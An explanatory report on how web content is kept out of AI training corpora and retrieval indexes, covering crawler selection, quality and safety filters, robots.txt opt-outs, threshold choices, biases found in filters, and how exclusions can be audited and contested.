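# Auditing and Contesting What Is Excluded from AI Training Data and Retrieval Indexes

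## What gets excluded, at which stage, and by whom

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from a training corpus, a collection of text or other data that its developer assembles. Many assistants also fetch documents from a searchable store, called a retrieval index, while they answer a question. Neither the corpus nor the index holds anything close to the whole web. An exclusion is a decision, by a person or a program, that keeps content out of either one. A developer's software may make hundreds of billions of these decisions for a single model.

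A publisher or a community may complain that a developer removed material without good reason. Others may complain that the developer kept material it should have removed, such as medical details about a private person or a novel whose author had refused permission. Calling a document wrongly removed means only that the filter's stated purpose did not call for removing it, as when a rule against pornography removes a page of medical advice. A document is wrongly kept when the stated purpose did call for removing it. Either way, the person complaining has to know which step removed or kept the document and who controls that step.

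### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a small clinic publishes advice on contraception, in English, on its website. Before a model can learn from that page, it has to be fetched by a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds. The largest companies run their own crawlers. Most other developers rely on Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Companies with their own crawlers may use it too. OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl in its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content.

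The clinic's page may drop out here without anyone having judged its content. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff to describe how the organisation chooses pages. Common Crawl scores each web domain by harmonic centrality, which is the sum, over all other domains, of one divided by the number of link steps from that domain to the one being scored. A domain that many others can reach in few steps therefore scores high. Every page inherits its domain's score, and pages that the crawler has not visited lately get a bonus. The crawl stops at a monthly quota of about three billion pages, while the database of known addresses held 25 billion in August 2023. The archive's main crawl engineer told Baack that the common belief that it contains the entire web is "absolutely not true". A clinic that few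 sites link to has a poor chance of being included.

Apart from fighting spam, Common Crawl does not select by content. Its director argues that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs the archive to include it, so whoever uses the archive should do the sorting. Developers therefore do the sorting themselves, using filters. A filter is a rule or program that determines which documents stay, and its removed set is all the documents it took out.

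*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for web text at each step of such a pipeline.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After the address blocklist, the rules on length, symbols, repetition and spam phrases, and the English-only filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
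| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The clinic's page is first checked against a blocklist, a list of words, addresses or sites that trigger removal. The Olmo developers used one to drop spam and adult sites by address, before any program had read the text. Simple rules then discard pages that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols or too few letters, or repeat themselves. Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language, and only those it labels English are kept. Together, these steps account for about 85 percent of the documents removed between the first row and the last. Nobody could tell from that total alone how many pages were removed because of their address and how many because they were in Polish.

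Deduplication accounts for most of the remaining exclusions. If the clinic copied its advice from a national health service, the software treats the two pages as near-identical and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. The advice is kept either way, but the clinic may no longer appear as a source for it.

The remaining documents go to a quality classifier, a model that scores them by how closely they resemble examples someone has chosen as good. The Olmo developers used plain-language explanations from an online forum and collections of chatbot conversations and instructions as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. Many pipelines then remove documents that score below a threshold. Olmo 3 uses a more graduated approach, described below.

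Other filters remove harmful content and private information. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus that *Olmo 3* replaced, reports filters for toxic language and personal data that can remove a whole document or only a passage within it. For its collection of academic PDFs, the Olmo 3 team also considered whether a document was meant for the public, since a bank statement and a conference paper may both link a named person to an employer, but only the paper was meant to be published. One language model checked the first page for personal information, a second identified the type of document, and a set of rules removed the types not intended for publication. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs then in the pool.

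Commercial developers describe similar steps with fewer numbers. Before deduplication, OpenAI (2025) excludes entire sources, namely aggregators of personal data and sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. According to an OpenAI help page, the company also filters what remains to reduce personal information. The GPT-6 Astra summary also lists safety filtering, which is developers' term for removing text they think a model should not learn from, such as instructions for making weapons. The order of these steps varies by developer and affects which filter an exclusion is attributed to, because a filter can only remove what earlier ones have left.

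In the last step, mixing, the Olmo developers sorted their 9.7 billion web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then decided how often each group would appear in training. In an example curve from the report, the lowest 40 percent by quality are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Documents in between are down-weighted relative to the best, which is not exclusion because the model still learns from them, only less. A weight of zero does exclude documents, and a developer who reports only what the "filters" removed will miss those exclusions. In Olmo 3, this stage cut the number of web documents by two thirds. At most one in eighty documents from the original snapshots reached the model, and probably fewer, since the count for the mix seems to include repeated copies.

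### How much text survives a filter

Document counts give little information about single filters. The clearest numbers on those come from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which measures how many tokens, the words and word fragments that a model splits text into, remain after each of several common filters. Each percentage is a share of the same random sample of about 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text from before 2023.

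| Filter, applied to the same unfiltered sample | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English classifier alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone (at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of") | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb recipe (these three and similar rules together) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

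The top three rows of the table are separate trials, not successive steps. If the three filters acted independently, together they would leave about 6 percent of the text (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). The RefinedWeb recipe, which contains all three and more, leaves 13 percent, so the filters must remove many of the same pages. A page in Slovak, for example, fails the English classifier and usually the stop-word rule too, so dropping only one of them would not usually bring it back. Auditors therefore cannot calculate the total removed by adding up what each filter removes, and a page may need several decisions reversed before it returns.

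The 2.1 percent figure also calls for caution, because Mohri and colleagues elsewhere estimate that DCLM-Baseline keeps roughly 1 percent of Common Crawl, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. That would be 1.6 percent of the 240-trillion-token pool from which they drew their sample. Part of the gap probably arises because a small sample contains proportionally fewer duplicates than the full archive, so deduplication removes less of it. These figures don't measure whether the removal was a good idea. That requires an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one component, in this case a filter. In the same paper's ablations, sufficiently large models ended up better when trained on the unfiltered text.

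### From a web page to an answer

An assistant can also find the clinic's page when someone asks about contraception, whether or not the model trained on it. This kind of retrieval has its own crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build a search index, and fetchers that open a single page because a user asked for it. The large vendors give each role its own name so that site operators can treat them differently. OpenAI calls its training crawler GPTBot and its search crawler OAI-SearchBot, and a site can block one and allow the other. Google offers a setting, Google-Extended, that lets a site keep its content from being used to train future Gemini models without losing its place in Google Search.

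Few of the sites that Mehri and colleagues examined make use of the distinction. Of 569 websites of young software and finance companies, 15 blocked a training crawler while leaving every AI search crawler open, and only three blocked a search crawler at all. Such companies want visitors, so publishers may well behave differently. (The researchers' own company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers.)

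Indexing follows the crawl. Google states in its guide for site owners that it does not guarantee a page will be crawled, indexed, or shown in results. Its software groups similar pages and selects one to represent the group, much as deduplication does in training. Google may also leave a page out of the index because its quality is low or because its owner has added a tag that forbids indexing. The search engine then ranks the indexed pages for each query, using hundreds of factors. The system's operator may add rules about which sources to use, for instance a list of approved medical sites. A search company may also delist a page, which removes it from search results but leaves it online.

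Last, the system picks a few passages from the highest-ranked documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Passages it doesn't pick have no influence on the answer, so a low rank can have the same effect as absence from the index, at least for that query, whereas a document given a low weight in training still has some influence on the model. The remedies for low rank and absence differ, because a missing page must be added to the index before a change to the ranking can help it.

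Blocking a crawler may not exclude a site completely. According to OpenAI, sites that block OAI-SearchBot do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers but may still appear as navigational links. When a user asks ChatGPT to visit a particular page, the site's robots.txt rules may not apply. By contrast, a site that disables Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher for user requests, prevents Claude from retrieving its pages to answer a user's question.

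### Whose decision it is

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a site's operator asks named crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. It is the main way to express an opt-out, a publisher's or person's stated wish that their content not be used for a given purpose. Mehri and colleagues point out that the technical standard describes its rules as "not a form of access authorization". A crawler can ignore them, so honouring an opt-out is technically the developer's choice. Many developers publish a promise to do so. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for example, describes its training crawler as respecting robots.txt rules "where appropriate", as well as paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs.

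European law makes some exclusions mandatory. The EU's Copyright Directive permits the mining of lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. No such law requires developers to apply a quality threshold. A page may therefore be missing because of a developer's preference, a publisher's wish or a legal obligation, and a complaint that suits one of these reasons will be useless against another. For example, the clinic can quickly remove its own opt-out but has no power to lower a developer's quality threshold.

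Opt-outs were a marginal cause of exclusion until 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly that changed by auditing 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely reused corpora derived from Common Crawl. About 4,000 were the domains that contributed the most text, and 10,000 were drawn at random. The audit used monthly archived copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a token as restricted by robots.txt if the token's domain completely barred at least one of several crawlers run by AI developers or web archives.

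By that measure, about 1 percent of the tokens in the full corpora were restricted in mid-2023, and between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest contributors, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent within a year. News sites had the highest share, with nearly 45 percent of their tokens in the sample of large domains restricted, up from 3 percent. Restrictions began to rise steeply just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that site operators could block.

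These numbers measure how much text publishers closed to new crawling. When a newspaper restricted crawlers in its robots.txt, developers who respect the file could collect less text from then on, but nothing was removed from the three existing corpora. The restrictions also varied by developer. Across the largest domains in C4, OpenAI's crawlers were fully blocked on 25.9 percent of tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's on 13.3 percent each, and Meta's on 4.1 percent. Terms of service covered much more text than robots.txt, placing some restriction on the use of 45 to 55 percent of tokens, although most automatic crawlers ignore them.

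An opt-out may reflect a platform's default rather than the publisher's wish. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Between 0.7 and 3.8 percent of them opted out, depending on the country. These shares are smaller than those in the 2024 audit, but Lawenda counted sites rather than tokens, and popular sites opted out several times more often than the rest. Defaults set by web platforms and hosting companies produced between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs. On the Czech list, a single template from the shop platform Shoptet accounted for 78 percent. On platforms that refused AI training by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites opted out, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had to switch the refusal on.

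Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a default opt-out counts as the rightholder's own decision. Defaults also add a party to check when tracing an exclusion, because a website builder may have opted our clinic out without the clinic knowing. Lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl's archive missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler rarely enter the archive.

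### Undoing an exclusion

A retrieval index can change quickly. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust after a site edits its robots.txt. If the clinic removes a mistaken block, its pages may be eligible to appear in answers again within days. If an index contains a page it should not, the operator can delete the entry and the system stops fetching it.

A trained model has no comparable entry to add or delete. What it learned is spread across billions of numerical weights, so a missing document stays missing until someone retrains the model. *Olmo 3* reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including 47 days of pretraining, the long first phase that uses most of the web text. At two dollars per processor-hour, that comes to 2.75 million dollars, and the leading commercial models are much larger,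 so nobody will retrain one for the sake of a single clinic.

A developer can partly repair an exclusion with less effort by adding the text in a later training phase. This still means more training, though the Olmo team's second phase took only about a day and a half. A retrieval system can also supply the missing text at answer time, but only when it looks something up. Text that a developer wrongly kept is even harder to fix, because deleting it from the corpus does not change a model that has already learned from it. Opt-outs have the same limit. When a site blocks Anthropic's training crawler, the signal covers the site's "future materials", and the same presumably applies to the general "no AI training" signal that the company began to recognise on 30 October 2026.

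A filtering mistake can also affect more than one model. Baack found that developers keep reusing a handful of filtered versions of Common Crawl, whose creators do not revise the filters in response to criticism after publication. A page left out of one of these versions is missing from every model trained on that version. These are reasons to catch errors in a training filter before training starts, while errors in an index can more safely wait until someone complains.

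### Auditable and contestable

An exclusion is auditable if the people responsible recorded it well enough for someone who didn't make the decision to check what they did. The natural place for this is an exclusion record, a document stating what they removed, by what rule, why, on whose authority and with what measured effect. An exclusion is contestable if people can challenge it and someone hears the challenge, answers with reasons and can change the outcome.

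A developer can keep a record of what it excludes without having to answer complaints, and vice versa. Suppose a developer publishes its blocklist and a clinic finds its own address there, under adult content. The clinic now knows what happened, but it can do nothing about it if nobody at the company has to reply. Anthropic, for example, invites site owners to write in if they believe its crawlers are not working as described. Such a channel is useful, but without a record, the person who opens the message may be unable to establish whether the page ever reached the corpus or which of a dozen filters dropped it, and can then only restate the policy.

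Exclusion is harder to contest when several parties may be responsible. If a clinic's page is missing from a model's training data, Common Crawl may have ranked the site too low to fetch, the clinic's website builder may have blocked the crawler on its behalf, the maker of a reused corpus may have filtered the page out years ago, and the model's developer may never have seen it. Each can truthfully refer the clinic to another. Baack's proposals for Common Crawl include a formal way to request changes to the crawl, which would at least oblige Common Crawl to consider the clinic's request.

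## Finding the value judgments in a filter

If the clinic learns which filter dropped its page, the explanation will probably be a score, such as 2 when the developer required 3. A program produced the score, but people made the choices behind it. A reviewer can look for those choices in five places: the examples used to represent good text, the people or models that labelled pages, the categories of harm, the threshold, and the benchmark the developer used to judge the filter a success.

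### The examples that stand for "good"

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's training data shows how much a filter depends on the examples used to train it. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the developers trained a classifier on two sets of text. The good set held Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The other set was unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier learned to use the words in a document to estimate how likely the document was to come from the good set, so the developers didn't have to define quality.

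Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a score amounts to. For an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both piles,

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of document x in the good pile and p_web(x) its probability on the ordinary web. A kind of page three times as common in the good pile as on the web scores 0.75, and one a third as common scores 0.25. Good writing helps only if it is commoner in the good pile. A careful page on a subject that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors neglect can therefore score badly.

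*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines whose writing OpenAI's filter excludes. The researchers needed one kind of text by writers from many backgrounds, so they collected 910,000 articles that newspapers at 1,410 American high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. They used the schools' ZIP codes to add census and education data. OpenAI had not released its filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description, using public substitutes for WebText and the books. Their replica distinguished the high-quality reference texts from ordinary web text with about 92 percent accuracy.

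In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the subject affected the score most. Pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, with length and pronouns held equal, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5 points.

The researchers then compared average scores across 968 schools. Larger schools and schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest once they controlled for the others. Schools in a wholly urban county scored about 7 points higher than schools in a wholly rural one, and a doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of about 1 point. Together, the effects can produce a larger gap. By the study's coefficients, a city school's articles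 would average roughly 14 points more than a rural school's if the city school had eight times as many students and was in an area where homes cost four times as much and the share of graduates was 50 percentage points higher.

Richer schools may score higher because they publish better newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues did not test that directly, but they compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality and found little agreement. Scores did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those rated unreliable. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (r = 0.12) but varied a great deal with the question the candidate had answered. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

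The study has limits. All the schools used the same website template, so the sample probably leaves out the poorest schools and some of the richest. ZIP codes describe neighbourhoods rather than authors, and the school-level factors explain only 14 percent of the variation in scores. The researchers also measured scores rather than removals, and they did not train a model on the results.

OpenAI said the filter was meant to remove "low quality documents", but Gururangan and colleagues note that the GPT-3 paper does not precisely define quality. Without a definition, nobody can show that the filter wrongly removed a particular student's article, so anyone who wants to complain has to challenge the choice of examples instead.

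### Who or what did the labelling

Many newer filters rely on written instructions to a language model. The most widely copied instructions come from FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus. The developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) prints the prompt, which adds a point for each of these steps:

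| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Material that bears on education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content |
| Third | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently |
| Fourth | Clear teaching material, like a textbook chapter with exercises, at no higher than grade-school level |
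| Fifth | Outstanding, thorough and easy to follow, with nothing non-educational or complex |

A page does well if it resembles a school textbook. It loses points for advanced content, for mixing instruction with other material, and for covering something useful that schools don't teach. The developers deliberately set the level low so that Llama would not favour technical pages such as research abstracts. None of the five steps depends on whether the page is true. The clinic's advice on what to do after a missed contraceptive pill is useful to adults, but the prompt doesn't make clear whether it would earn two points or three.

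Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to imitate its scores. They report that the classifier has an F1 score of 82 percent at the chosen threshold. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher with the share of pages scored 3 or higher that the classifier accepted. The figure therefore measures how well the classifier copies Llama, not whether either model would agree with a teacher.

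In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested both models by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The small classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7 percent of the pages crossed the threshold. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the prompt gives points for coherence, and the rewriting may also have changed some of the content. Still, if two clinics publish the same advice, the filter could include one and exclude the other because of their house styles.

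They also asked master's students to apply the FineWeb-Edu prompt to 100 pages, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the original labeller. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that human labellers often apply values chosen by a manager or client. When the labeller is a model, whoever writes the prompt chooses the values. A reviewer needs to know which model was used as well as the prompt, because two models can score the same page differently under one prompt. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reused the FineWeb-Edu prompt with a different model, and called its comparison with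 the original filter inconclusive for that reason.

The scale has also spread to other languages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German version that uses a model from the French company Mistral as the judge. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers chose their judge by testing candidates on 100 texts, half of which they had rated by hand. The rest were English pages from FineWeb-Edu, translated into Romanian but keeping the English classifier's scores. The researchers therefore chose a judge for Romanian partly by how closely its scores matched those of a small classifier that imitates Llama's ratings of English text.

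### What counts as harm

Filters for harmful content require a different judgment, about which harms count and what evidence of them is enough. Developers can apply the same list of offensive words very differently. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 excluded any page with a single listed word, whereas the rules in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) allow up to ten. Those rules also exempt pages that a classifier scores above 0.3 for mathematics or web code, so they remove a sexual health page with eleven listed words but keep a programming page with the same words. The exemption may well be sensible, but it reflects a decision about which subjects deserve more leniency.

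*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) argues that toxicity filters assume that offensive language is recognisable without context and that everyone would find the same language offensive. Developers usually protect privacy by looking for items such as email addresses and phone numbers, but the paper argues that whether a disclosure does harm depends on who is disclosing what to whom. A filter that searches only for contact details will keep a page that names a patient and gives her diagnosis.

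Whether to filter out a category of content at all is also a choice. Desai and colleagues report that the makers of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus that many developers have used, mostly documented its toxic language and left it in.

### Where the threshold falls

GPT-3's developers did not use a fixed threshold. For each page, their program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's score. With their setting (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page works out as

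P(keep) = (2 − score)^−9.

The filter always kept a page that scored 1. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of being kept, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6 percent chance, and one that scored 0 had a 0.2 percent chance. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but they deliberately let in a few that looked unlike their good examples.

The formula also helps show how much the score differences in the school-newspaper study affect which articles are kept. Suppose two articles score 0.30 and 0.37, a gap equal to the study's difference between wholly rural and wholly urban counties. Their chances of being kept are 0.8 and 1.2 percent. The filter would remove nearly all such articles from both places, but the urban ones would be almost 50 percent more likely to be kept.

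The same kind of filter can be far more lenient if the developer needs more text. *The Pile* (2021) reports setting α to 3 because that gave a corpus of the desired size. This setting kept 24 percent of the web text it was applied to, whereas GPT-3's setting would have kept 6 percent. At α = 3, a page with a score of 0.3 has a 20 percent chance of being kept. For *OBELICS* (2023), a corpus of web pages with images, the developers used a similar classifier with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, citing "simplicity".

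FineWeb-Edu's developers tested several thresholds by training small models on 28 billion tokens each, and a threshold of 3 gave the best average on their benchmarks. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 therefore excludes about 4 trillion more tokens, which is more than a quarter of FineWeb. The developers rounded scores to whole numbers before applying the threshold, so the actual cutoff is about 2.5, halfway between "superficial" and "appropriate for educational use".

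### The benchmark that made it a success

Developers can fairly reply that they cannot train on everything ever written, and Gururangan and colleagues agree that some selection is inevitable. An ablation showing that a filter improves the model is a better reason to use it than taste. FineWeb-Edu's developers tested their filter by training two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb-Edu and the other on plain FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The plain FineWeb model scored 33 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on ARC.

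The reason is only partial, though, because it depends on the tests. A filter that looks for grade-school teaching material did well on grade-school science questions, as expected. Nait Saada and colleagues show how circular this can be. They tried several collections as the good examples and measured the results on ARC-Easy, the simpler part of ARC. The best collection was ARC-Easy itself. With some of the other collections, models trained on the highest-scoring web pages did better on the test than models trained on unfiltered data, but were worse at predicting text from the good examples. The researchers conclude that these filters help by removing noise rather than by finding text that resembles the good examples. A developer who claims to have selected "text like Wikipedia" may be wrong even when the scores have gone up.

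A benchmark average also doesn't measure how a filter affects a model's performance on text outside the benchmark, such as tweets or forum posts. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, for many kinds of writing. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for the FineWeb model and 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On the comparison set of tweets by white users, it was 99 and 192. The FineWeb-Edu model was therefore much worse at predicting tweets in general, and somewhat more so for those in African American English. It was also worse at predicting posts from misogynist forums, which many developers would count as a gain.

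Sometimes the trade can be measured. While building the main FineWeb corpus, the developers tested a rule that drops pages where few lines end in punctuation. It removed 10.1 percent of tokens and gave an average accuracy of 42.85 percent. A milder version, which kept pages where no lines end in punctuation, removed 5.8 percent and gave 42.72 percent. They chose the stricter rule, discarding another 4 percent of the text for a gain of 0.13 points, which may be no more than noise. Someone who wanted to keep poems or recipe lists, whose lines often lack end punctuation, might have chosen the milder version.

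A filter's advantage may also disappear as models get larger. The FineWeb team acknowledges that most of its experiments were small, and in Mohri and colleagues' ablations, large enough models did better without filtering.

Some developers don't use a benchmark at this stage at all. The developers in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) wrote their own prompts for each subject area, and had models use them to rate sample pages from 0 to 4. They then calculated each filter's efficiency as

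e(F) = (average rating of the kept text − average rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed.

Removing text at random gives an expected efficiency of zero, and removing the lowest-rated pages first gives the best possible result. Efficiency is useful for comparing filters, but it depends on the ratings being correct. If the prompt produces ratings that are too low for some kind of page, a filter that removes those pages will look efficient.

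### A list that people wrote

Some exclusions involve no classifier. In 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder belonging to Surge AI, a company that supplies human feedback for training models. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* summarises the spreadsheet, which listed the websites Surge's workers could and could not use when writing prompts and answers to help refine Anthropic's Claude. More than 120 were permitted, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. More than 50 were forbidden, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

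The list applied to fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's answers, not to the web text Claude first learned from. It is easier to read than any classifier, since a site is either on it or not, but the reasons behind it are much harder to find. Tom's Guide guesses that they involve copyright and licensing, and notes that Reddit had sued Anthropic over its data. Those concerns could explain Reddit's exclusion, but Bloomberg also guards its copyright and was permitted. A judgment of quality does not explain why Harvard was permitted and Stanford was excluded.

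Anthropic told Business Insider that it had not known about the list, which its contractor had reportedly drawn up independently. Surge took the document offline. Stanford could have learned of the decision only through the leak, and if it had objected, Anthropic could not have explained a decision it did not know about. A reviewer of a hand-written list should therefore first ask who wrote it and whether the company relying on it has seen it.

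### Filtering as archival appraisal

Archivists have long argued over how to judge whether a document is worth preserving, which they call appraisal. Desai and colleagues argue that people who build training corpora do much the same thing without admitting it. In both cases, a few people choose from a mass of cultural material, others build knowledge on what they keep, and what they leave out becomes hard to notice. Archivists came to recognise these gaps, which they call the "silences of the archives", when historians looked for records of ordinary or marginalised people and found few. They responded by documenting their reasons for what they keep and, in some cases, by asking the communities concerned to help set the criteria.

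The comparison is imperfect in several ways, some of which Desai and colleagues point out. Archives preserve records and keep them available, whereas developers select text mainly to make a model perform well. Archivists usually know where a collection came from, but most training corpora include little or no information about the origin of their documents. Scale is the biggest obstacle, since spending one second on each of the 252.6 billion pages the Olmo 3 developers started with would take about 8,000 years. Archivists can also leave an offensive document in place and attach a note for readers, but a note in a catalogue has no effect on a model trained only on the text.

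The consequences of exclusion also differ. Papers that an archive declines may be destroyed, while a web page that a filter drops normally stays online. But declined papers can be offered to another archive, whereas a page dropped by one developer's filter may also be dropped by others, because developers tend to copy each other's filters.

The duty to explain still applies, provided that it attaches to the rule and not to each document. Nobody can justify 250 billion decisions, but a developer can justify one prompt, one word list and one threshold, and can consult people about them before running the filter. Desai and colleagues suggest such consultation on criteria for toxicity and quality. Gururangan and colleagues observe that archives have their own record of preferring colonial voices over colonised ones, so archives do not offer a neutral standard to copy.

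### Questions to put to a filter

The sample answers below are ones that a developer using FineWeb-Edu could give, except for the last, which is invented.

| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What is the filter for, in terms that would let someone call a removal wrong? | To keep pages useful for teaching up to grade-school level. Dropping a clear introduction to photosynthesis would be an error. Dropping a tax guide would not. |
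| What defined "good"? | A five-point prompt, published in full. It asks about school topics and coherence but not about accuracy. |
| Who applied the definition, and who checked the results? | Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled 460,000 pages and a smaller model imitated it. The 82 percent F1 score measures agreement with Llama, not with people. |
| Would the same content pass in a different style? | Not always. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had pages reworded to resemble Wikipedia, 6 to 7 percent of them moved above the threshold. |
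| What counts as harm, and does context matter? | The educational filter has no harm category. An earlier step drops adult sites by address, whatever the individual page contains. |
| Why this threshold, and what would the next one keep? | It gave the best average in small trial runs. One point lower would keep 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. |
| Which tests improved, and what got worse? | MMLU and ARC improved. The model became worse at predicting tweets, Reddit posts and general web text. |
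| If people wrote a list of sources, who approved it and why is each site on it? | A contractor drafted it and the data team approved it in March. Twelve sites are on it because of their licence terms and three because of spam. |

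## Measuring who and what a filter removes

A developer can describe a filter's design from its own files, but to find out whether the filter worked, someone has to read part of the removed set and count. The count gives an error rate, which is the share of removals that were wrong, and removal rates for different groups of writers, subjects or places. The error rate and the differences between groups don't predict each other. A filter against pornography may remove far more pages about actresses than about judges and still make few mistakes, while a filter that makes many mistakes may remove pages about both at similar rates.

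### Keeping something to audit

A pipeline that deletes pages as it runs leaves an auditor nothing to inspect. Storing every page is expensive, but a random sample is enough. A sample of one in 100,000 of the pages that the Olmo 3 developers started with would contain about 2.5 million pages, few enough to store on a laptop. The developer should draw this sample before the first filter and follow it to the end of the pipeline. If the sample included only removed pages, an auditor could count the clinics that the filter removed but not how many there had been, and so could not calculate a removal rate.

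For each page, the developer should store the text, the URL, the scores and every rule that the page failed. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, illustrates why recording only one failed rule is not enough. It reports how many documents and tokens each rule removed. In one group of three rules, the counts add up to the group's total, so the paper counts each removed document under a single rule, presumably the first it failed, and leaves out any others. An audit should also report both documents and tokens, because the two counts can rank rules differently. In *FLUX*, the stop-word rule removed almost nine times as many documents as the rule on average word length, but only about a fifth as many tokens.

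The auditor then chooses which removed pages people will read. To draw a stratified sample, the auditor divides the removed set into parts, for example by rule, score or type of site, and takes some pages from each, so that rare kinds of page get enough attention. When a filter uses a blocklist of addresses, the largest sites on it should form a separate part, since one mistaken entry can remove millions of pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which used its own blocklist of 4.6 million domains, reports that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

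### Judging the sample

Two people read each sampled page without seeing its score or each other's verdict, and decide whether the filter's stated purpose called for removing it. A third person settles disagreements. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, used this method on filters with an unusually clear purpose, which was to keep benchmark questions out of the mathematics problems that models train on. Training on those questions inflates a model's benchmark score. Some of the filters used a language model to measure how similar each training problem was to a benchmark question, and removed any problem whose similarity exceeded a threshold.

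Xin's two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of one training problem and one benchmark question, and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. They could also answer "uncertain", so Xin calculated the results twice, once without the uncertain pairs and once counting them as the filter's mistakes. The best filter used a language model's verdicts, and in one part of the sample its share of correct removals fell from 95 to 81 percent when uncertain pairs counted as mistakes. Before anyone read a label, Xin had set a target of 90 percent correct removals, with uncertain pairs counted as mistakes. None of the similarity thresholds reached it, and Xin reported the failure instead of lowering the target.

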